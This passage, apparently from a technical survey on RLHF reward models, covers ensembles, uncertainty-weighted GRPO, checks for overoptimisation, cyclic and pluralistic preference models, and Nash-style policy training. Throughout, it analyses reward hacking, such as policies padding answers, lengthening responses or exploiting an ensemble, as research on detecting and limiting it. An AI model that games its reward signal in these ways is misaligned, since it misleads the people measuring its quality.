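The studies also differ on the minimum rule. Coste and colleagues found that it matched or beat a single reward model at every KL weight, while Eisenstein and colleagues judged it worse overall than their other rules. The size of the members seems to matter. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, with different pretraining seeds, the minimum won slightly more often than the mean with 220-million-parameter members (72.7% against 72.1%) but less often with 3-billion-parameter members (88.3% against 90.0%). When members are weak, a low score from one of them may be the only warning of a bad response, but when they are accurate, the minimum discards four useful scores out of five. Coste and colleagues' members were small and trained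 on labels that were often wrong, so they are closer to the weak case.

Hahami and colleagues attribute the weak results from taking the minimum to ensembles whose members are too few or too correlated. That can't be the whole explanation, because Coste and colleagues used ensembles of the same size, whose members were probably at least as correlated.

A more recent comparison found almost no difference between the rules. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. The best single model, chosen on separate problems, selected a correct answer for 9. The policy that generated the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the comparison could easily have missed a small advantage for one rule.

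### Five small members or one larger model

A team with enough compute to train five reward models could instead train one that is several times larger. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of these options, though neither of the 2023 studies was designed to compare them at equal compute. Five members with 770 million parameters each total 3.85 billion, somewhat more than one model with 3 billion. The ensembles below use the mean. The last two rows give scores from the larger T5 judge, after PPO at the lowest KL weight available for both sizes.

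| Test | Five of 770 million, same pretraining seed | Five of 770 million, different pretraining seeds | One of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 win rate | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 win rate | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Reddit summaries, score after PPO | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, score after PPO | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The larger model beat the ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed in all four tests, though two of the margins were small. Against the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, it won two tests and lost two. At the smaller scale, one model with 770 million parameters beat both kinds of ensemble, each made of five models with 220 million parameters, in all four tests. On Reddit summaries, the single model's win rate was 79.2%, compared with 72.1% for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

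The judge belongs to the same family as the reward models and may agree more with larger ones for reasons unrelated to quality. Even so, a team with a single pretrained network should probably try a larger reward model before building an ensemble. The two can also be combined, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger and trained on more data.

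### Adjusting the policy update instead of the reward

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value function with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A single badly overrated response can therefore distort the update for the whole group.

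*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one padded with bold text and buzzwords gets 20. Normalizing by the group's mean of 9 and standard deviation of about 6.6 gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so the policy learns to pad its answers.

The paper's remedy uses the width of the reward model's prediction interval, which comes from the quantile method described earlier. For a 90% interval the steps are:

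1. Convert each response's interval into a noise variance, (width/1.645)².
2. Subtract the average noise variance from the group's reward variance. The remainder, S, is the estimated variance of the true rewards.
3. Multiply each response's (reward − mean)/√S by the weight S/(S + its own noise variance).

Suppose the padded answer's interval is 20 wide and the other three are 2 wide. The noise variances are then about 148 and 1.5, and S is about 5.9. The padded answer gets a weight of 0.04, which reduces its advantage from 1.66 to 0.17. The good answer gets a weight of 0.8, but its advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.33 because the method still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the padded answer has pulled up to 9, and then divides by a smaller number. The method therefore mostly stops the policy from imitating the padded answer but still discourages the good one. Weighting the mean in the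 same way would help. Step 1 also seems to make the noise variance four times too high, because it divides the interval's width by 1.645, when a normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide.

On the half of the UltraFeedback test responses with the narrowest intervals, the predictions of the paper's reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings. An ordinary ensemble explained 63% on the half where it was most certain. This suggests that the intervals identify reliable scores well, but the paper doesn't test them in policy training, so their effect on reward hacking is unknown.

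*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead makes small, repeated updates to the reward model during policy training, using information from the policy itself.

### Warning signs during training

A reward model with low validation loss can still be overoptimised. Among Coste and colleagues' five single reward models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses were. Useful checks for overoptimisation therefore have to use responses from the current policy.

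**Rank correlation between members.** Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a response, the Spearman correlation for five responses is 1 − Σd²/20. For example, if one member ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. If the second member's ranks later become 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, it drops to 0.3. The average correlation fell during PPO, especially when the KL weight was low and the models had different pretraining seeds. A fall means that the policy is producing responses whose ranking is no longer determined by the preference comparisons used to train the reward models.

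**The gap to a reward model left out of training.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out model's score as the measure of overoptimisation. Because each model has its own zero point, a team should compare how much each score has risen since training began. If the ensemble's score is up by 2.0 and the held-out model's by 1.8, most of the gain is probably real. If the ensemble's gain later reaches 3.0 while the held-out model's falls to 1.5, the policy is exploiting the ensemble. The held-out model should have a different pretraining seed or, better still, different training data.

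When Coste and colleagues trained policies on the mean of the ensemble's scores, the variance between members' scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When they penalised variance, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. But a policy trained with this penalty learns to keep the variance low, so a steady variance is weaker evidence that training is going well.

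All of these checks can miss an error that every member shares, and a held-out model with the same bias will miss it too. Counting simple features of the responses, such as lists, is also useful. Comparing the counts for the policy's output and the training data makes a rise in lists from 8% to 50% of answers obvious. People or a model with different training also need to judge a regular sample of responses.

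How often to check depends on the model, because a stopping point that is safe for one may be far too late for another. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained with ordinary PPO, began to hack its reward after about 10,000 steps, with the reward still rising while the win rate slowly fell. The 9-billion-parameter version began hacking at about 1,500 steps, and soon after step 2,600 its reward collapsed and its win rate fell to zero. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no clear collapse.

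## Preference models that do not give each response one score

The ensembles described so far consist of models that score each response and learn those scores from people's choices between pairs. Some alternatives still score each response but train on ratings or use a simpler loss. Others predict the result of each comparison directly, without scoring each response, so they can represent preference cycles.

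### Learning from ratings

A regression reward model learns from ratings of individual responses. If annotators rate a response's helpfulness at 4 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is the squared difference, 2.25. Because the loss does not compare responses, the scores have a fixed zero and mean the same thing across prompts.

Public datasets used to contain either ratings or choices, which made it hard to compare the two methods fairly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale, then chose between them and marked the choice as slightly better, better or much better. The NVIDIA team dropped pairs with no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 for training, and started every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

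The strength of each choice, m, is 1, 2 or 3, and a Bradley-Terry loss can use it in two ways:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)
scaled loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose annotators marked one response as much better (m = 3) and the score gap is already 3. The margin loss still pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.5, because it treats a gap of 3 as an even chance. The scaled loss counts the pair three times, and its slope has fallen to 0.14. The table shows how each model did on RewardBench.

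| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on five qualities, including helpfulness | 92.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Margin loss | 91.5% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled loss | 93.7% |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the standard error is about half a point, and the gap between regression and the scaled loss is too small to show which is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in them. The combined model did best, probably because ratings and choices contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

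Regression suits tasks that need an absolute standard, such as discarding every response below a certain score. Bradley-Terry scores don't provide one, and the best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

Other choices may affect the trained policy more than the loss does. With the same reward model, Wang and colleagues reached 58.6 on ArenaHard using PPO and 85.0 using REINFORCE, although the REINFORCE policy also wrote longer answers.

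### Learning only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs to get only the order of responses right. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a model that scores them 0, 1 and 10 misjudges the gaps, but best-of-n sampling still returns the same response. An ordinary classifier can therefore replace the Bradley-Terry model. It splits each pair into two separate examples, labels the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser, and learns to tell winners from losers:

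loss = −log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected)).

The reward is then s, the classifier's output before the logistic function. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, which are awkward to train on pairs.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss depends on the scores themselves as well as the difference between them. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 1.18, while 0.5 and −0.5, which are also 1 apart, give 0.95. The classifier therefore tends to centre the scores for each pair on zero, much as the centring term does. Its labels also don't reflect the quality of the other response, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad answer that lost to a mediocre one.

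Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gold reward models supplied the labels and judged the results of best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers usually did better, and their lead grew as more of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are rarely that accurate, which favours the classifiers.

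The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model, preferring the response with the higher gold score with a probability given by the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. The classifier's advantage therefore came from estimating a single score better from noisy data, not from capturing preferences that the Bradley-Terry model misses.

The argument about order also applies less well to PPO, which maximises average reward. A policy that always gives the middle response and one that gives the best and worst equally often both earn an average of 1 under the true rewards, but the distorted scores give the second an average of 5. The gaps between scores also determine how far the policy moves against the KL penalty. Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling, where neither problem arises.

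They also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, people may find such comparisons strange, and even a gold model's preference between responses to different prompts can depend on the arbitrary constant it adds for each prompt.

### What a single score cannot represent

Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects prevail in different comparisons. For example, a person's preferences would form a cycle if they preferred response A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity.

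The log-odds of a choice, log(P / (1 − P)), show why no set of scores fits. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between two scores, so around the cycle they must add up to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

If people make each choice 70% of the time, each log-odds is 0.85 and the total is 2.54. The model fits these choices best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

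A single score can fail even when there is no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, but A to C only 62% of the time. With scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for A, B and C, the split is:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
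|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

People still prefer A most and C least, so the scores give the right order but the wrong probabilities. These preferences violate what Cattelan calls strong stochastic transitivity, which requires people to prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C, whichever is higher (here 73%).

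Violations of this kind are common in games where one strategy counters another. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) estimated that over 70% of triplets of professional StarCraft II players violate a similar condition. Language model responses don't play against each other, so that figure shows little about how often preferences between responses violate it.

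### Reading both responses together

The most direct way to allow cycles is to give a language model the prompt and both responses in one input and train it to output the probability that the first response is better. Because the model scores each pair separately, its preferences can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model can also use information that is only available when the responses are compared, such as a factual contradiction between them.

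One drawback is that the model's answer depends on the order of the responses. Most language models process each token using only the text before it, so the first response affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Suppose the model gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 55% when A comes second. Averaging the two log-odds (0.85 and 0.20) gives A a 63% chance and removes the inconsistency, but it needs two passes. Shuffling the order during training takes less compute but doesn't fully solve the problem. People show a milder version of this bias. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%.

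The other drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 passes, or twice that if each pair is run in both orders. For 16 responses this means 120 or 240 passes, compared with 16 for a scoring model. A knockout tournament needs only 15, but its winner can depend on how the responses are paired. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response that sits out the first round always wins.

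Giving the model both responses at once did not improve accuracy in the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues. A model that directly picked the better response scored 90.0% on RewardBench, and one that first generated a justification scored 88.1%, both below every scoring model in the earlier table. The training set was small, though, and NVIDIA has since adopted reward models that reason about two responses at once for its Nemotron models.

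### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed a model that can represent cycles but reads each response only once. Their General Preference Model turns each response into a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, and the score for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The preference probability is σ(s), as before. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and a response compared with itself gets 50%. In matrix form, the score is (Ra)·b, where R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign.

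With two entries of unit length, each vector is a point on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from A to B. A response therefore beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Placing three responses 120 degrees apart produces a cycle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
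C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

Each response wins its comparison with probability σ(0.866), or about 0.70. Unit vectors alone can't give a probability above about 0.73, because the sine never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the score by 0.1 in the training loss, which raises the score from 0.866 to 8.66 and the probability to more than 0.999.

For longer vectors, the model splits the entries into pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt. In principle, each pair can capture a different aspect of quality. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k entries can represent any pattern of preferences among k responses. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case with vectors of the form (r, 1), because the formula then gives r(A) − r(B). However, such vectors don't have unit length.

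Scoring 16 responses takes 16 passes through the network. The 120 comparisons that follow are only a few multiplications each.

### A clear winner beside a cycle

The same geometry makes it hard to represent one response that beats everything else. Add a fourth response, D, to the cycle above. The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so

s(D over A) + s(D over B) + s(D over C) = 0

wherever D lies. If D beats one of the three, it must lose to another. An excellent answer therefore can't beat three flawed answers that form this cycle.

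Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that vectors with four or more entries can represent a cycle and a clear winner together, but that for any fixed length some cycle still leaves no room for the winner. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

If D's score is 2 points above the others, D beats each of them at least 73% of the time, because the cyclic part can subtract at most 1 from that lead in the two-entry case. On artificial data with a clear winner and a cycle, the two-entry General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle. The hybrid learned both, faster and more accurately than the four-entry General Preference Model.

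### Results on constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built their test cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on four criteria. They looked for sets of three responses in which A beats B on one criterion, such as honesty, B beats C on another, such as helpfulness, and C beats A on one of the criteria used. They labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the General Preference Model got 100% of comparisons right and a Bradley-Terry model got 50.0% to 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 66.7%.

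The training and test comparisons used different pairs from the same small datasets. The result confirms that the model can learn cyclic preferences, but it is not evidence that people have them, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Modelling cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because each RewardBench prompt has only one chosen and one rejected response, and a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. The vectors may have been easier to train than the score.

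The advantage mostly disappeared when Huang and colleagues retested both models on the harder RewardBench 2.

| Model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model, 2 entries | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model, 4 entries | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid, score and 2 entries | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Hybrid, score and 4 entries | 57.1 | 70.7 |

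The hybrid's lead is small for a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. Huang and colleagues cite its results on ties as evidence that it handles complex preferences, but in that domain the 8-billion-parameter hybrid beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 0.98 points. Scores there change in steps of that size, which suggests that the domain has about 102 prompts and that the lead amounts to one prompt.

Its two parts also overlap. If the vectors carry only cyclic information, they should average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part had probably learned some of the overall ranking too.

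### Training a policy without a score to maximise

If preferences form a cycle, no response is best and there is no score for PPO to raise. The usual alternative treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Each tries to write the response that the preference model prefers. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

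The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing its answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. In the 120-degree cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes A, B and C equally often wins 50% of the time against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to write it every time.

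Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced this approach for language models, with a KL penalty that makes the equilibrium unique. A widely used later method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), repeats three steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each response's average chance of beating the others.
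3. Train the policy so that the log of each response's new probability divided by its old one approaches η × (win rate − 0.5), where η sets the step size.

Suppose the policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Their win rates against the policy are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.58. With η at 5, C becomes about 1.5 times as likely because it beats A, the most common response, while B becomes about two thirds as likely. Once C is common, B wins more often and becomes more likely in turn.

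The policy can therefore keep cycling without converging. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for methods of this type, but only for the average of all the policies produced during training, and a laboratory normally keeps the last one. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges, at least when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. Nash-MD trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the starting model, made by multiplying powers of their probabilities, so a response that has suddenly become common is less likely in the blend than in the current policy.

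### Do cyclic preference models produce better policies?

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with SPPO and with their own variant, general preference optimisation (GPO), which uses average log-odds instead of win rates. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions. The adjusted win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards long answers. These are the results after three rounds, with preferences from either the Bradley-Terry model (BT) or the General Preference Model (GPM).

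| Preference model size and method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Adjusted, BT | Adjusted, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

The General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate in every comparison, but this advantage reversed each time the win rate was adjusted for response length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model rewards complete answers that cover several aspects of a request, though the results are equally consistent with ordinary reward hacking through longer responses.

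Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid, including on the adjusted measure. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the hybrid's policies reached 46.8% on ArenaHard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model, both trained with SPPO. Part of this gain came from changing the preference model during training. In round t, the schedule multiplies the difference in scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The most successful version therefore relied mainly on a single score per response, since the first round ignores the cyclic part and the third gives it a weight of only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the difference in scores.

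### Are the cycles real?

The main objection to all these models is that cycles may be rare or may just be noise. Measured cycle rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many cycles noise would produce. A judge who flips a coin for each of three comparisons produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Even a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, produces one 12.7% of the time.

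Most published rates of cycles are for language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the order of the responses to limit position bias. Noise alone could produce all these rates. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) found that judges become less consistent as the set of responses grows. Noise would also cause this, since a larger set has more groups of three in which a cycle can occur, and ten responses contain 120 of them.

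Repeating the comparisons gives a better test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to zero. If a judge instead makes each of those three choices 70% of the time, the cycle appears in 34% of rounds and its reverse in only 3%. So if a judge's cycles keep running in the same direction, noise alone doesn't explain them.

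*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices that involved probabilities of winning, using statistical tests that allow for noise. It found only 11 violations of transitivity, seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may follow one of several consistent orders each time it chooses, and that cycles appear only when researchers pool its repeated choices. Majority voting among people can produce cycles in the same way.

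Zhang and colleagues present three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi, A, B and C, as an example of a preference cycle that arises even under fixed criteria. However, their explanation is that some evaluators would prefer B to C while others would prefer C to A, which is disagreement between people. The four ratings for each answer total 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, so a single score could rank them.

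None of these studies measures how often one person's preferences between language model responses form a stable cycle, and the usual training data can't show it. Most datasets contain one pair per prompt. The InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine responses at once, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. To measure this, each person would have to compare all three pairs from a set of three responses, several times and in a random order.

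## Training an ensemble to represent people who disagree

A population can produce a preference cycle even if every person ranks responses consistently. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each choice splits two to one, and the majority choices form a cycle. Collecting more labels would only measure these shares more precisely. If an ensemble had one member per group, its members would correctly disagree about every pair. Conservative rules for combining scores treat such disagreement as a sign of error, but here the ensemble is meant to learn it.

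The next table shows how well different models reproduce the shares. The error is the squared difference between predicted and actual share, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model | A over B | B over C | C over A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.028 |
| Best single ranking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Best two rankings | 5/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0.025 |
| Three rankings, equal weights | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

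The Bradley-Terry model has to give all three responses the same score. A single ranking does much worse because it predicts that everyone agrees. The best pair of rankings is A, B, C and its reverse, but nobody in the population holds the reverse ranking. Only the three-member ensemble matches the shares exactly. The General Preference Model could also represent this cycle, but it would treat the population as one judge with cyclic preferences.

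### What one score learns from a mixed population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses in the pool.

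Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every score is zero, which requires for each response y that

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z),

where both averages run over the responses z in the pool. The right side is y's Borda count. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher count gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a free score for each response, whereas a real reward model has to fit all its scores with one set of weights.

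Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. The fitted model therefore scores B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 58% of people choose B over A, when only 40% do. Without C in the pool, A would have scored higher than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. If the people who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's count would drop to 40% and A would win.

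Many teams clean their data by replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training, which can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the 60/40 example, A wins both of its contests and comes first.

Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 20 points. The average effect is +3.2, yet 80% of users vote against it. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit using comparisons alone.

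### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when people choose A over B is

−log Φ[ (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ],

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people choose A. If A divides opinion and its standard deviation is 2, the prediction drops to 69%. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores, so it can represent a response that half of people love and half hate. Its predicted share is the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting half.

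To measure hidden context across a dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value revealed the conflict between the labels, even though the model was not given the instruction behind each one.

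The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
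| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, scored by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, and the distribution alone did not help. This method gives a reply a low score if any one standard rates it poorly. That is useful for blocking harmful content, but it would also suppress a joke that a few people dislike. The disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people with different values.

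*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) learns the reward distribution from ratings instead of choices. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per point when a rating is above the prediction and 0.1 per point when it is below, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. Dorka fits 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A small network weights the attributes based on the prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single values.

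Dorka's reward model loses some of the disagreement it is meant to keep, because its final step takes a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles. If a response always rates 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, every averaged quantile is 0.5. A true mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1. Dorka also leaves training on conflicting labels for the same response to future work, so the quantiles mostly describe how ratings vary across similar responses. A policy trained with an extra penalty for low quantiles produced fewer responses with very low predicted scores, at a similar average reward, but those scores came from the same reward model used to train it.

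Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models draw the two scores in a comparison independently, as if different people had judged each response. The win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A therefore cannot all exceed about 62%, a known limit for non-transitive dice, so even the categorical version cannot reproduce the two-to-one splits above. It also cannot show whether the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. An ensemble can show this because each member scores every response.

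### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble so that its members split the way people do. Each member j has a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and casts its whole weight for the response it scores higher:

predicted share for y over y′ = total weight of the members with r_j(y) > r_j(y′).

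The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (predicted share − actual share)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting policy. If 70% of people prefer y, members with about 70% of the weight should too. The size of a member's score gap doesn't count. Halpern and colleagues justify this partly by the behaviour of trained policies: with a weak KL penalty, a policy almost always gives the response that its reward model scores higher.

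An ensemble with one member per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody observes the annotators' full preferences. Finding an ensemble that exactly matches the vote shares is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with m responses where the share for every pair is known exactly. If the shares come from consistent rankings, such an ensemble always exists with m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members.

The proof relies on the difficulty of checking whether a set of vote shares is possible. For example, no population of people with consistent preferences could have 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, because any ranking satisfies at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%. With many responses, such checks become very hard. A fast method for finding exact ensembles would also show whether a given set of shares is possible. By known results, a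 fast check of this kind would give a fast method for minimum feedback arc set, the classic NP-hard problem of finding the ranking that violates the fewest of a list of demands such as "A before B".

An approximate ensemble can be small, for the same reason that an opinion poll can. Pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers y, the share among the k people has a variance of

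p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The expected error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one choice of k people must do as well as the average. About 1/(4ε) members are enough for an error of ε, or 25 for an error of 0.01, however large the population is. Eight members guarantee an error of at most about 0.031. The argument shows that such an ensemble exists but gives no way to find it.

Under another theorem, an ensemble can drop members with extreme views without losing much calibration, but the theorem's constants are too loose for small ensembles. Suppose people side with the majority 84% of the time, so even the best member disagrees with at least 16% of judgements. If an outlier is a member that disagrees about five times as often as the best one, the theorem can be used to exclude a member only when ε is below about 0.001. The polling argument guarantees an ε that small only with about 250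 members.

### Fitting the members one at a time

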